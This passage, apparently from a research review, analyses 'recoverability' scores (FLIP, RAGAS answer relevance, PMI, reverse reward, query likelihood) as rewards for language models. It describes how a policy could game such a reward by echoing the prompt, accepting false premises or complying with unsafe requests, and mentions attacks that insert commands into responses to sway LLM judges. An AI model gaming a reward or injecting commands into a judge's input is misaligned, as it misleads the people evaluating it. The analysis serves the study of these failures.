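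Wang and colleagues suggest that small models are better at guessing the question than at judging answers because they learn to generate text earlier and better than they learn to evaluate it. If so, FLIP's advantage should fade as models grow, and it does, except on Focus. With the six larger models, pairwise judges scored 36.1% on Math and 32.9% on Factuality, while FLIP scored 26.3% and 27.9%. The gap was widest for Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters, which scored 59.2% on Math as a pairwise judge and 25.7% with FLIP.

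On Focus, FLIP using Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters competes with much stronger models. It scored 72.2%, about the same as GPT-4.1 as a judge (73.4%) and better than Claude 3 Opus (66.5%). For a developer mainly worried about off-topic answers, a small model that guesses instructions may be a cheap replacement for a large judge.

Reward models trained on human preferences are better still. Skywork-Reward-V2 is a family of small classifiers trained on 26 million pairs of better and worse responses. One is built on the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which Wang and colleagues also used for FLIP.

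| Part of the benchmark | FLIP with Qwen3-0.6B | Skywork classifier built on Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| Focus | 65.7% | 79.5% |
| Factuality | 28.4% | 58.0% |
| Math | 26.3% | 71.6% |
| Precise instruction following | 24.6% | 40.0% |

The two columns aren't strictly comparable, because the Skywork figures come from a public leaderboard that gives partial credit where Wang and colleagues give none, but this can't explain a gap of 45 points on Math. A model of this size trained on labelled examples can tell right answers from wrong ones fairly often, and FLIP doesn't elicit that ability. Wang and colleagues recommend a trained reward model wherever a suitable one exists, and FLIP where nobody has preference data for the subject.

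Wang and colleagues also combined FLIP with the judges by taking a majority vote, for each small model, among FLIP and the three judging methods. The vote scored 20.4%, far below FLIP's 34.5%, and on Focus accuracy fell from 59.6% to 32.5%. Three of the four votes came from judges that did worse than chance under the same rules, so this tests the effect of adding noise more than the effect of adding a fact-checker. Wang and colleagues think an adaptive combination might work, with FLIP catching off-topic answers and judges handling requests that a model should refuse. Their results don't rule that out, but the judge would have to be good enough to supply the information about correctness that FLIP lacks.

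The similarity measure also affects accuracy. Averaged over the four Qwen3 models, word-level F1 picked the best response 37.4% of the time, and BERTScore, which matches words by their meaning in context, did so 36.1% of the time. Comparing a single embedding for each instruction (a list of numbers that represents its meaning) gave 27.7%. Asking Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters to rate how similar the two instructions were gave 31.8%, and asking the guessing model itself gave 21.0%. The most widely used recoverability score for question answering nevertheless uses embeddings.

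### Answer relevance in systems that look things up

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) systems look up documents and pass them to a language model, which uses them to answer a question. RAGAS is a popular software library for evaluating such systems. One of its metrics, answer relevance (or relevancy), estimates how well an answer addresses the question by working backwards from the answer. *REANIMATOR* (2025) sets out the procedure:

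1. A language model reads the answer and writes several questions that it could be answering.
2. An embedding model converts the real question and each generated question into a vector.
3. The library computes the cosine similarity between the real question's vector and each of the others. This is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.
4. The average of these similarities is the score.

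Suppose the correct reply about the Moon leads to three questions: "Why do we always see the same side of the Moon?", "How long does the Moon take to turn on its axis?" and "Does the Moon rotate?" If their similarities to the real question are 0.95, 0.80 and 0.75, the answer scores the average, 0.83. The false reply that the Moon does not spin could easily lead to the first and third questions too.

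RAGAS generates three questions by default. The language model also decides whether the answer is non-committal, such as "I don't know", and if it is, a multiplier reduces the score to zero. *All for law and law for all* (2025) tests how much each part contributes, using questions about contracts. Without the multiplier, answers written under a basic prompt and under a carefully tuned one both scored about 0.9. Generating five questions instead of three also changed very little. The paper concludes that the metric mainly reflects how often a system gives non-committal answers.

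In that test, the multiplier caught the evasive answers, and the part of the metric that reconstructs questions barely distinguished the two sets. This is awkward for a recoverability score, which is supposed to be especially good at catching evasion. A developer who only wanted to detect evasion could run the non-committal check alone.

The most direct evidence on wrong answers comes from *Evaluation of RAG Metrics for Question Answering in the Telecom Domain* (Roychowdhury, Soman and colleagues, 2024), which tested RAGAS on 715 expert-written questions about telecommunications standards. For each question, the system retrieved one passage and a language model answered from it. The retriever picked the wrong passage for roughly a quarter to a third of the questions, and those answers were usually on the subject but often wrong. The paper compares answer relevance with factual correctness,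 a separate RAGAS metric that checks an answer's statements against a reference answer. The table gives average scores on both metrics for four of the paper's seven set-ups, with higher scores being better.

| Set-up | Answer relevance: right passage | Answer relevance: wrong passage | Factual correctness: right passage | Factual correctness: wrong passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, BGE embeddings | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.24 |
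| Mistral 7B, LLM-Embedder embeddings | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.22 |
| GPT-3.5, OpenAI embeddings | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.26 |
| Mistral 7B tuned on telecom instructions, adapted BGE embeddings | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.82 | 0.38 |

When the system retrieves the wrong passage, factual correctness falls sharply and answer relevance barely changes. Cosine similarities occupy a narrow range, so the raw drops exaggerate the contrast, and it's fairer to divide each drop by the standard deviation of the scores. In the first row, answer relevance then falls by about 0.4 standard deviations and factual correctness by about 1.7. Answer relevance falls by about 0.8 standard deviations in the GPT-3.5 set-up and doesn't fall in the last row.

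The scores also depend heavily on the embedding model. Answers of similar accuracy average 0.90 in one set-up and 0.36 in another, so a value such as 0.8 has no fixed meaning. Roychowdhury and colleagues blame treating cosine similarity as an absolute score, since many embedding models give even unrelated sentences a high similarity. They also found that some generated questions were wrong and others were trivial paraphrases. When they compared the metrics with expert judgements, faithfulness (whether the retrieved passage supports the answer's statements) and answer correctness were more trustworthy than answer relevance.

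A metric can agree closely with human raters without having been tested on bad answers. *ragR* (2026), which presents a version of these metrics for the R programming language, reports that its scores closely matched those of two annotators. In two of its three experiments, with 30 questions each, the annotators rated every answer fully relevant, and the automatic averages were 0.950 and 0.883. A test with no irrelevant answers can show that a metric rarely gives relevant answers low scores, but not that it would give an irrelevant answer a low score.

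### Reconstructing the question to detect made-up answers

*InterrogateLLM* (2024) uses the same operation to detect hallucinations without consulting any outside source. A language model answers the query, then a model reconstructs the query from the answer several times. An embedding model compares the reconstructions with the original query, and if they differ strongly, the method flags the answer as a possible hallucination. The reasoning is that when a model makes things up, its answer drifts away from the correct one, and the queries reconstructed from that answer drift too.

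This should work well when the answer points to one particular question. Suppose a user asks who starred in *Casablanca*. "Humphrey Bogart and Ingrid Bergman" leads back to that film, while "Clark Gable and Vivien Leigh" leads to *Gone with the Wind*. Recoverability tracks truth here because each cast belongs to one film, which the guessing model can identify from the names.

But suppose the model had replied, "*Casablanca* stars Clark Gable and Vivien Leigh." The sentence is just as false, yet anyone could recover the question from it. Naming the subject of the question, which is ordinary good style, hides the error. An error is also hidden when the false detail doesn't answer any neighbouring question. "Ada Lovelace was born in 1820" is wrong by five years, but it can only answer a question about when she was born.

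This kind of detector is therefore better suited to bare answers than to the full sentences that chatbots usually write. A badly wrong reconstruction is a reason to suspect an answer, but an accurate one is little evidence that the answer is true. Using the method as a reward, however, rewards the policy for accurate reconstructions.

### Responses that restate the question

Wang and colleagues added echoes to RewardBench2, which was not designed to include them. For each instruction, they picked one of the worse responses at random and inserted a paraphrase of the instruction written by GPT-5-mini. They measured how far FLIP's accuracy fell. For comparison, they attacked the judges by inserting commands, such as a command to give the response the highest score. FLIP remained the most accurate method at every model size.

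This result is weaker evidence of FLIP's robustness than it seems, because FLIP began well ahead of the judges and could lose more accuracy than they did and still finish first. The attacks on the two kinds of method also differ in strength. Wang and colleagues point out that developers may have trained general-purpose models to resist commands aimed at judges, but nobody has trained a model to ignore restated instructions when guessing the original instruction.

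The attack was also fairly mild. F1 counts exact word matches, so a verbatim copy of the instruction could raise the score more than a paraphrase. The paraphrase was also only part of a full response, and the rest still influenced the guess. If a response only restated the instruction, the guessing model would have nothing else to work from. FLIP's prompt offers some protection by telling the guessing model not to follow the response's specific phrasing too closely.

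In reply to the worry about echoes, Wang and colleagues argue that responses which begin by repeating the instruction are relatively rare, and that simple rules can discourage or detect them. They also observe that such responses are often good and come from models that follow instructions well, and they maintain that the guess at the instruction still depends on the substance of the response.

The claim about rarity fits poorly with their own count. Before any training on FLIP, their OLMo 3 model reproduced the whole prompt in 5.3% of its responses to an instruction-following benchmark, reproduced part of it in 29.3%, and paraphrased it in 34.3%. A program can find verbatim copies easily, but a paraphrase is much harder to distinguish from a normal opening sentence. Repetition may well accompany quality when models have no incentive to repeat. But it isn't guaranteed to once repetition raises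 the reward, because a policy can then learn to repeat the prompt without answering it.

Guo, Huang and Kong (2026), in *PMIScore*, go further and argue that copying should get a low score in the first place. Their method measures how engaged a reply is with the conversation before it. They pair conversations with their real replies, shuffle the replies to make mismatched pairs, and train a small neural network on a language model's embeddings to tell real pairs from mismatched ones. The score is the logarithm of the network's output, which, with the loss function they chose, approaches the PMI as the data grow. The scores correlated well with human relevance ratings on a collection of multilingual dialogues, which supports using PMI to spot generic and off-topic replies.

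Guo and colleagues say that a reply which only copies the conversation has low PMI because it adds no new information. This doesn't follow from their definition. PMI measures how much more probable a reply is after this conversation than after others, not whether it adds anything new. Suppose one in 1,000 replies to "My presentation was a disaster" repeats those words, but only one in a million replies overall consists of them. The copy then has a PMI of log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. Copying scores low only if people are no more likely to say the words after hearing them than at any other time. That may hold for short, common remarks, but it is unlikely for a long and specific question put to a chatbot.

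### Good answers that give little away

A reward can also fail by scoring good answers too low. Wang and colleagues' test left out the two parts of RewardBench2 where this is most likely, Ties (with its one-word answers) and Safety (with its refusals). Their accuracy figures for FLIP therefore cover only the kinds of request where recoverability is most likely to work.

Wang and colleagues reply that exact matching handles single words and short phrases better, with no need for a reward model. But exact matching requires a known right answer, and the main attraction of recoverability is that it doesn't. Without a reference answer, a policy trained on a recoverability reward would be rewarded for turning "Paris" into "The capital of France is Paris". That does little harm, though it would annoy a user who had asked for one word. Wang and colleagues did find that FLIP beat the judges on short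 and medium responses too, when all four candidates were of similar length. Its lead was largest on long responses, which contain more clues to the instruction.

Corrections of a false premise pose a subtler problem. Take the question "Why is the Great Wall of China visible from the Moon?" A good reply explains that it isn't. A model that sees only this reply may well guess "Is the Great Wall of China visible from the Moon?" After the clean-up, the guess has eight words, all of them among the real question's nine, so F1 is 16/17, or 0.94. A reply that invents a reason why the wall is visible would lead the model to the user's exact question and score 1. The difference is small, but it always favours the reply that accepts the mistake, and GRPO learns from such differences between responses to the same question.

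Refusals lose by a wider margin. Suppose one request in 100 is unsafe and the policy answers every unsafe request, and no other, with "I can't help with that". The sentence has a probability of 1 after an unsafe request and 1/100 overall, so its PMI is log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits. It reveals that the request was unsafe, but not which unsafe request it was. A detailed harmful answer could reveal the request almost completely and score 18 bits or more, so training on this reward would push the policy towards complying. A more specific refusal, such as "I can't help you get into your neighbour's email account", would close most of the gap because it restates the request. The incentive to echo could therefore be useful here if the starting policy already writes such refusals.

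In *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated the mutual information between queries and responses in 20,000 pairs of better and worse responses from a public safety data set. Half the pairs were replies to safe queries and half to unsafe ones. They used two models, Qwen2 and Mistral, each with about 7 billion parameters. For both kinds of query, the preferred response had the higher value in some pairs and the lower value in others. With safe queries, the less preferred response tended to have the higher value. With unsafe queries, the safe response tended to have the higher value, which seems to contradict the calculation about refusals.

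How they measured this may explain the result. At each word of a response, they computed the model's uncertainty about the next word without the query and with it, then averaged the difference over the length of the response. Averaging favours short responses, because the total information a response can reveal about a query is limited, however long the response is. In the example above, the five-word refusal reveals 6.6 bits in total, or about 1.3 bits per word, while a 300-word harmful answer that revealed 18 bits would average only 0.06.

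A more basic difference from PMI is that the measure uses the model's uncertainty before each word and ignores the probability of the word that follows. One-word responses to the same query, such as "Paris" and "Lyon", therefore get the same value. The finding of Zhao and colleagues is good evidence that preferred responses aren't always more closely tied to the query, but it can't show how often a backward model would rank the preferred response first.

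Zhao and colleagues split the pairs in half by how much the two responses differed in their mutual information with the query, then trained models on each half with DPO. The models trained on the pairs with similar mutual information did better on safety tests. For Mistral, the advantage was 1.3 points on one test and 4 on another. They therefore modified DPO to put less weight on whichever response in a pair has the higher mutual information, which runs against the idea of rewarding it.

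## Selection experiments: choosing the best of several answers

Researchers can also test a recoverability score by using it for best-of-N selection and checking whether the picked answers are better than the model's ordinary ones. This is a harder test than scoring labelled answers, because selection will pick any bad answer that happens to score well. In experiments on chat replies, general questions and maths problems, the picked answers have usually been better, but how much better depends heavily on what they are compared with.

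### Chat replies

Li and colleagues, who brought the mutual-information score into dialogue research in 2016, tried two versions of it. One subtracts a language-model term:

log p(r|q) − λ log p(r).

The other adds a backward-model term:

(1 − λ) log p(r|q) + λ log p(q|r).

The two versions are equivalent under Bayes' rule, but in practice they needed different procedures. A program can compute the subtracted term word by word, so that version can steer a reply as the model writes it. However, p(r) is high for fluent sentences as well as dull ones, and penalising it produced ungrammatical replies. Li and colleagues therefore applied the penalty only to the first few words, which largely determine the rest. They used the backward term to rerank a long list of finished candidates. They chose the weights that gave the best BLEU score, which here measures overlap with human-written replies. This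 gave the forward and backward terms roughly equal weight.

They trained models on 23 million Twitter exchanges and, separately, on OpenSubtitles, a collection of 60 to 70 million lines of film dialogue. Subtitles don't show who is speaking, so they tested the subtitle models on film scripts, which do. The ordinary subtitle model was so repetitive that four stock replies, including "I don't know" and "Oh my god", made up 32% of its output. The table shows how much each version of the score helped. Diversity is the number of different word pairs per 100 words generated.

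| Training data | Method | BLEU | Different word pairs per 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | Forward model only | 4.31 | 10.7 |
| Twitter | Language-model term subtracted | 4.86 | 17.5 |
| Twitter | Backward-model term added | 5.22 | 27.0 |
| Subtitles | Forward model only | 1.28 | 1.4 |
| Subtitles | Language-model term subtracted | 1.74 | 6.6 |
| Subtitles | Backward-model term added | 1.44 | 3.0 |

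Reranking with the backward model worked best on Twitter but fell behind on subtitles. Li and colleagues think this is because nearly all the subtitle model's candidates were dull, which left little to choose from.

Crowd workers then compared replies to 1,000 Twitter messages, with five judges for each pair. On average, they preferred the reranked replies to the forward model's by 0.11 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.14). They also preferred the reranked replies to those of an older system, which treated replying as translation, by 0.29. The older system used more varied wording than the reranked model, with 35.1 different word pairs per 100 words, so the judges weren't just rewarding variety.

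But Li and colleagues had told the judges to prefer replies that were more specific to the message, which is close to what the score measures. The result therefore confirms that reranking made replies more specific, but is weaker evidence that they were better. In a separate test of overall quality, the reranked replies averaged 3.84 out of 5, but the judges didn't rate any other system's replies for comparison.

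One message in the Twitter data said that the writer's parents had played the song "Touch Too Much" at their wedding. The forward model's reply was "I have no idea what you're talking about", and the reranked reply was "How old are they??" The second reply is livelier, but neither is correct or incorrect. Few messages in casual conversation have a correct answer, so these experiments test whether the score helps avoid generic replies but provide little evidence about how it ranks false ones.

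Zhang and colleagues went further with DialoGPT and selected replies by the backward score alone. For each Reddit message, a 345-million-parameter version of the model sampled 16 replies, and the backward model picked one. The picked replies had 46 different word pairs per 100 words, compared with 26 for greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next word. Of the two measures of overlap with human replies, BLEU was lower for the picked replies (3.9% against 4.6%), but METEOR, which also gives credit for matches between related words, was higher (11.2% against 9.8%). The picked replies were also longer, averaging 17 words instead of 12, which would be expected if longer replies give more clues to the message.

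People clearly preferred the selected replies. Zhang and colleagues showed judges pairs of replies to 2,000 messages, with three judges for each pair, and asked how relevant, informative and human the replies seemed.

| Question put to the judges | Preferred the picked reply | Preferred the ordinary DialoGPT reply |
|---|---|---|
| Which is more relevant? | 52% | 40% |
| Which is more informative? | 54% | 41% |
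| Which is more likely to be by a human? | 54% | 41% |

The picked replies even beat those written by Reddit users, by 48% to 43% on relevance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that many of the human replies were erratic or relied on internet jokes that the judges didn't know.

The human judgements are more informative than the automatic scores here. Beam search, which looks for the most probable whole reply, got higher BLEU and diversity scores than backward reranking, yet the judges preferred ordinary DialoGPT replies to beam search replies. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the backward score, because the reranked replies came from random sampling and the ordinary ones didn't. A random choice from the same 16 samples would have been a better comparison.

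Selection can't have produced many replies that echoed the message, because the judges were unlikely to prefer them. Reinforcement learning on the same score did produce many.

### Answers to general questions

Yerram and colleagues tested backward scoring on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 requests that cover writing, reasoning and general knowledge. They had Google's Gemini-Pro-1.0 write 16 answers to each request and used each scoring method to pick one. A version of GPT-4 then compared the picked answer with its own answer to the same request. Language-model judges tend to favour long answers, so AlpacaEval also reports a length-controlled win rate, which estimates how often the picked answers would win without that bias.

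| How the answer was chosen | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Backward score from a model trained on reversed text | 32.44% | 24.35% |
| Backward score from an ordinary model, using a prompt | 29.19% | 22.68% |
| Forward score from Gemini itself ("self-scoring") | 27.05% | 17.66% |
| Forward score from a separate ordinary model | 24.27% | 17.13% |
| A single answer, with no selection | 24.38% | 18.18% |

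The separate ordinary models had the same design and training text whether they scored forwards or backwards, so the 4.9-point gap between them is good evidence that the direction of scoring matters. Training the scorer on reversed text added another 3.3 points, and models trained on text in both orders came in between. The raw win rates have standard errors of about 1.2 points, so the advantage of scoring backwards is better established than that of reversed training.

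The 8-point gain over a single answer is less certain than it looks, because the single-answer score comes from the public leaderboard rather than from a random choice among the 16 answers.

The advantage also shrank with other models. Yerram and colleagues repeated the test with answers from Mixtral 8x22B, an open-weight model, again comparing them with GPT-4's. The reverse-trained scorer had a length-controlled win rate of 31.8%, compared with 30.7% for self-scoring. When they compared answers from the smaller Mixtral 8x7B with answers from the larger Mixtral, the figures were 44.1% for the reverse-trained scorer and 43.6% for what appears to be self-scoring.

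The raw win rates still clearly favoured backward scoring, by 21.2% to 18.5% for the larger Mixtral and 47.0% to 41.9% for the smaller one. This is probably because the backward scorer tends to pick longer answers, which reveal more about the question and also do better with the judge. After the correction for length, choosing answers by Mixtral's own confidence in them worked almost as well as choosing by recoverability.

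AlpacaEval measures which answer GPT-4 prefers. GPT-4 may well reject an obviously false answer, but the win rates don't show whether backward scoring picked true answers more often or only picked fuller and more relevant ones.

### Maths problems

Maths problems have definite answers, so they can show whether selection favours correct solutions. Yin and colleagues fine-tuned their reversed model, LEDOM, on 100,000 worked maths examples. They then used it to choose among solutions from three maths-specialised models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Their score, Reverse Reward, combines the backward probability of the problem with the forward probability of the solution.

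The baselines were greedy decoding and a random choice among the candidates. GSM8K contains school word problems, MATH-500 contains harder competition problems, and AIME and AMC are American mathematics competitions. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Model | Choice of solution | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath | Greedy | 81.8 | 42.0 | 12.5 | 10.0 |
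| DeepSeekMath | Random | 81.1 | 40.7 | 18.6 | 9.0 |
| DeepSeekMath | Reverse Reward | 84.1 | 43.6 | 27.5 | 13.3 |
| QwenMath | Greedy | 95.6 | 78.0 | 55.0 | 16.7 |
| QwenMath | Random | 94.7 | 73.9 | 48.3 | 11.3 |
| QwenMath | Reverse Reward | 96.1 | 80.8 | 57.5 | 23.3 |
| OpenMath2 | Greedy | 89.8 | 64.0 | 40.0 | 10.0 |
| OpenMath2 | Random | 87.1 | 56.2 | 24.8 | 10.0 |
| OpenMath2 | Reverse Reward | 91.0 | 65.0 | 40.0 | 16.7 |

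The largest gains come from the smallest tests. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so QwenMath's rise from 16.7% to 23.3% means it solved seven problems instead of five. The AMC scores fit a set of 40 problems, on which DeepSeekMath went from five correct solutions to 11. Choosing answers at random would have given seven or eight correct solutions, so part of that rise reflects an unusually poor result for greedy decoding. On the larger GSM8K and MATH-500 sets, Reverse Reward beat greedy decoding by 0.5 to 2.8 points.

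Neither comparison shows how much of the gain came from recoverability. The obvious control would be to pick the solution with the highest forward probability, without using LEDOM. That might do well, because greedy decoding, which also favours probable solutions, already beat random choice by 7.8 points for OpenMath2 on MATH-500. Adding Reverse Reward gained only one more point. Another useful comparison would be majority voting, which picks the most common final answer and also needs no labels. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't compare their method with verifiers trained to recognise correct solutions.

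In one reported case, forward probability alone picked the wrong solution. Carla is downloading a 200 GB file at 2 GB per minute. When the download is 40% complete, her computer restarts, which takes 20 minutes, and she has to begin the download again. The correct total is 40 + 20 + 100 = 160 minutes. QwenMath's most probable solution included only the remaining 120 GB after the restart and counted the restart twice, for a total of 140 minutes. Reverse Reward picked a correct solution.

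The wrong solution describes a different problem, in which the download resumes where it stopped. Yin and colleagues present this as confirmation that faulty solutions make the problem harder to reconstruct, but one case can't show how often that happens. They also don't report how often LEDOM gives correct solutions a higher backward score than incorrect ones.

With OpenMath2, Yin and colleagues also applied the score while the model was writing a solution. After each step, they kept the four highest-scoring partial solutions and had the model continue from those. This did slightly better than choosing among finished solutions on three of the tests, but on AIME it solved two problems, while greedy decoding solved three and choosing among finished solutions solved five. They think the method discarded promising solutions too early. The score itself may have contributed, because early in a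 solution the surest way to make the problem recoverable is to restate the given facts, which doesn't bring the solution closer to the answer.

### What happens with more candidates

Wang and colleagues provide the best evidence on how results change when there are more candidates to choose from. They compared FLIP with their word-overlap baseline, which skips the guessing step, as they increased the number of candidates from one to 16.

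The experiments used 300 instructions from each of four benchmarks, with responses generated by Tulu 3. For IFEval, the responses came from an earlier training stage of the model, because the finished version was already too good at the task. Small OLMo 2 and Llama 3 models predicted the instructions for FLIP. IFEval and MATH scores are percentages, while Human Interest and AlpacaEval scores are quality scores from a reward model.

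| Benchmark | Selection by | N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 4 | N = 8 | N = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | FLIP | 54.0 | 58.1 | 59.7 | 61.2 | 62.5 |
| IFEval | Word overlap | 54.0 | 58.7 | 56.7 | 56.7 | 52.3 |
| Human Interest | FLIP | 30.0 | 30.2 | 31.1 | 31.3 | 31.5 |
| Human Interest | Word overlap | 30.0 | 29.4 | 29.0 | 27.7 | 24.7 |
| AlpacaEval | FLIP | 2.96 | 3.42 | 3.45 | 3.69 | 3.80 |
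| AlpacaEval | Word overlap | 2.96 | 3.51 | 3.23 | 3.39 | 3.15 |
| MATH | FLIP | 23.7 | 24.1 | 24.2 | 25.5 | 27.1 |
| MATH | Word overlap | 23.7 | 23.3 | 21.7 | 23.3 | 22.3 |

With two candidates, word overlap looked slightly better than FLIP on IFEval and AlpacaEval, but with 16 it was worse on all four benchmarks. A reward can therefore look useful under light selection and do harm under only slightly heavier selection. FLIP's results improved on all four benchmarks as the number of candidates grew, with small dips along the way. FLIP also beat using the same small models as judges, and some of those judges chose worse responses as candidates were added.

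Wang and colleagues conclude that FLIP's usefulness comes from the guessing step and not from counting words. The baseline's formula would give a verbatim copy a perfect score, but it also strongly favours short responses, so copying may not be the reason for its lower results in this experiment. Suppose an instruction has 12 words. A 240-word response containing ten of them has an F1 of 20/252, or 0.08, while a 24-word response with only six has an F1 of 12/36, or 0.33. The baseline would pick the short response even if it were much less helpful. FLIP avoids this bias because it compares the instruction with the guessed instruction, which is usually of similar length.

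The fall in quality is therefore clear evidence that selection can exploit a flawed score, but weaker evidence that echoing was the flaw. Counting how many of the picked responses copy the instructions would help to settle the question.

FLIP's score on IFEval rose from 54.0% to 62.5%, which is about 25 more instructions followed out of 300. On MATH, the gain was about ten problems, which could partly be luck. Yin and colleagues also found that results improved steadily with more candidates, up to 64, when they used Reverse Reward step by step on GSM8K and MATH-500.

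Choosing the highest-scoring of several responses can raise accuracy even if the score can't identify correct answers. Suppose that one response in ten is incoherent and always wrong, that 60% of the others are correct, and that the score is always lower for incoherent responses but otherwise unrelated to correctness. A single response is correct 54% of the time. With two candidates, both are incoherent only 1% of the time, so accuracy rises to 59.4%. With four it is almost exactly 60%, and adding more candidates makes practically no difference.

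FLIP's results on IFEval partly fit this pattern, since about half the total gain came from the second candidate. The slower improvement after that suggests that FLIP also detected subtler differences, such as whether a response followed a particular constraint. Many failures on a benchmark of precise instructions are departures from the request, which recoverability is best suited to detect.

### Why selection is a mild test

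With 16 candidates, the picked response typically ranks in about the top 6% by score of what the model would write, and with 64, in about the top 1.5%. A steady rise in quality up to 16 candidates shows that the score is a useful guide within that range, but the highest-scoring response in 10,000 might still be an echo.

The candidates also come from a model that was never rewarded for echoing. If one in every 1,000 Gemini-Pro-1.0 responses restated the question without answering it, about 13 of the 12,880 answers in the AlpacaEval experiment (16 for each of 805 requests) would have been bare echoes. Even if the backward scorer had picked every one and GPT-4 had rejected every one, the raw win rate would have fallen by about 0.4 points. That is well within the margin of error, so a serious flaw of this kind could have gone undetected.

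Responses that restate the question and then answer it are much more common. If they make up one response in 20, at least one will appear among 16 candidates for 56% of questions. A recoverability score may well favour them, but the picked responses would still contain answers, so a quality score or a win rate would hardly change. None of these experiments reports how often the picked responses restated the question, so selection may have made restatement more common without anyone noticing.

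Li and colleagues had larger candidate lists than the later researchers. Even with a search ten times narrower than in their main experiments, they averaged 173 candidates per message. But those were the replies to which the forward model assigned the highest probability, rather than random samples, so a longer list didn't necessarily contain more unusual replies. The forward term in their score would also have lowered the score of an improbable echo.

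Choosing the best of 64 samples moves the policy by at most 3.2 nats, according to the theoretical bound on best-of-N. Unlike reinforcement learning, selection doesn't make the model more likely to echo the next question.

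## Search engines: query likelihood and keyword stuffing

Unlike the models in the selection experiments, many web authors have a reason to raise their score, because a higher rank brings more visitors. Search therefore shows both how well a recoverability score works on text written for readers and what happens when authors write to raise it.

### Ranking two documents

*A Study of Smoothing Methods for Language Models Applied to Information Retrieval* (Zhai and Lafferty, 2004) presents the standard version of Ponte and Croft's query likelihood method. A program calculates each query word's share of the document, as in the "moon face" example, then smooths the shares so that a missing word gets a small probability instead of zero, and multiplies the results.

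A common form of smoothing, the Jelinek–Mercer method, mixes the word's share of the document with its share of the whole collection, C:

p(w|d) = (1 − λ) × (count of w in d / length of d) + λ × p(w|C).

In an invented example, the query is "moon rotation" and the collection includes two documents of 100 words each. One explains why the Moon always shows us the same face, and contains "moon" four times and "rotation" twice. The other advertises moon-shaped lamps, and contains "moon" three times but never "rotation". In the whole collection, one word in 1,000 is "moon" and one in 5,000 is "rotation". With λ = 0.5, the explanation gives "moon" a probability of 0.5 × 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.0205 and "rotation" a probability of 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.0002 = 0.0101. Multiplying these gives a score of 207 millionths. The advertisement scores 0.0155 × 0.0001, or 1.55 millionths, so it ranks far below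 the explanation.

The method also did well on real documents, whose writers weren't competing for a place in the ranking. Ponte and Croft compared it with tf-idf weighting, which scores a document by how often it contains each query word and how rare the word is elsewhere. Average precision, which is higher when relevant documents come nearer the top, rose from 0.187 to 0.223 on one set of queries and from 0.229 to 0.249 on another.

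### Stuffing the worse document

Now suppose the lamp seller adds the words "moon rotation" to the advertisement.

| Document | p(moon) | p(rotation) | Score (millionths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | 0.0205 | 0.0101 | 207 |
| Advertisement | 0.0155 | 0.0001 | 1.55 |
| Advertisement, query added once | 0.0201 | 0.0050 | 101 |
| Advertisement, query added twice | 0.0245 | 0.0097 | 238 |
| Advertisement, query added five times | 0.0369 | 0.0228 | 841 |
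| Only the words "moon rotation" | 0.2505 | 0.2501 | 62,650 |

Four extra words are enough to put the advertisement first. A document containing only the query scores highest, at about 300 times the score of the explanation.

Dividing by length stops a document from scoring higher just because it is long. If the lamp seller pasted the whole advertisement in twice, every word's share of the text would stay the same, and so would the score. But dividing by length also penalises any text that isn't in the query, including the explanation a reader came for.

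Smoothing keeps a document's score above zero when it lacks a query word, as a good document might if it used "spin" instead of "rotation". Zhai and Lafferty show that smoothing also gives more weight to matches on words that are rare in the collection. This helps to rank ordinary documents, but it also means that adding a missing rare word raises the score most. The first insertion of "rotation" multiplies the advertisement's factor for that word by 50, while the first insertion of "moon" multiplies its factor by only 1.3.

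Another form, Dirichlet smoothing, does more to stop very short copies. It adds μ imaginary words, drawn from the collection, to every document:

p(w|d) = (count of w in d + μ × p(w|C)) / (length of d + μ).

With μ = 1,000, the explanation scores 9.1 millionths and the two-word document only 2.4, because two words have little effect when smoothing adds 1,000 imaginary ones. But repeating the query three times raises the score to 12.6, and the advertisement with the query added twice scores 10.8. Dirichlet smoothing increases the number of repetitions a bare copy needs, but sets no useful limit on how far repetition can raise the score.

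The tf-idf formula that Ponte and Croft used as their baseline does have such a limit. In a document of average length, a word that occurs n times scores n/(n + 2), which is 0.33 for one occurrence, 0.71 for five and never more than 1. This reduces the gain from repeating a word, but a text that contains every query word still gets full credit for including them, even if it doesn't answer the query.

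### Reranking passages with large language models

Word counts can't show that a passage about the Moon's "spin" fits a question about its rotation, but a large language model can. *Improving Passage Retrieval with Zero-Shot Question Generation* (Sachan, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) used such a model to rank passages by the probability of the question given each passage.

An ordinary search method first picked 1,000 candidates from 21 million Wikipedia passages of 100 words each. The team gave each candidate to T0, an open language model with 3 billion parameters, followed by the instruction "Please write a question based on this passage". The program then averaged the log-probabilities that T0 assigned to the words of the user's real question, without having T0 write one, and sorted the passages by that average. The team didn't train T0 on any search data.

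A search counted as successful if at least one of the top 20 passages contained the answer. The table shows the average success rate over four sets of questions.

| First search method | Before reranking | After reranking |
|---|---|---|
| BM25, which matches words | 68.2% | 79.5% |
| Contriever, which compares embeddings and learned without labels | 70.0% | 80.1% |
| DPR, which compares embeddings and learned from labelled pairs | 73.3% | 81.5% |

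These are large gains for a method that needs no labels. They come from cases like the question of when *Beauty and the Beast* came out on DVD. BM25's top result was a passage about a different film, *Beauty and the Beast: The Enchanted Christmas*. After reranking, the top result was a passage with the 2017 film's release date, which was the expected answer.

A reward or a best-of-N selection depends mostly on the top choice, though, and the method did less well there. Sachan and colleagues compared it with monoT5, a model of the same size trained on labelled examples of relevant passages. When both reranked BM25's candidates for one set of questions, the passage that T0 ranked first contained the answer 36.1% of the time, compared with 44.2% for monoT5. The difference almost disappeared when the top 100 passages were counted, at 83.1% for T0 and 83.7% for monoT5.

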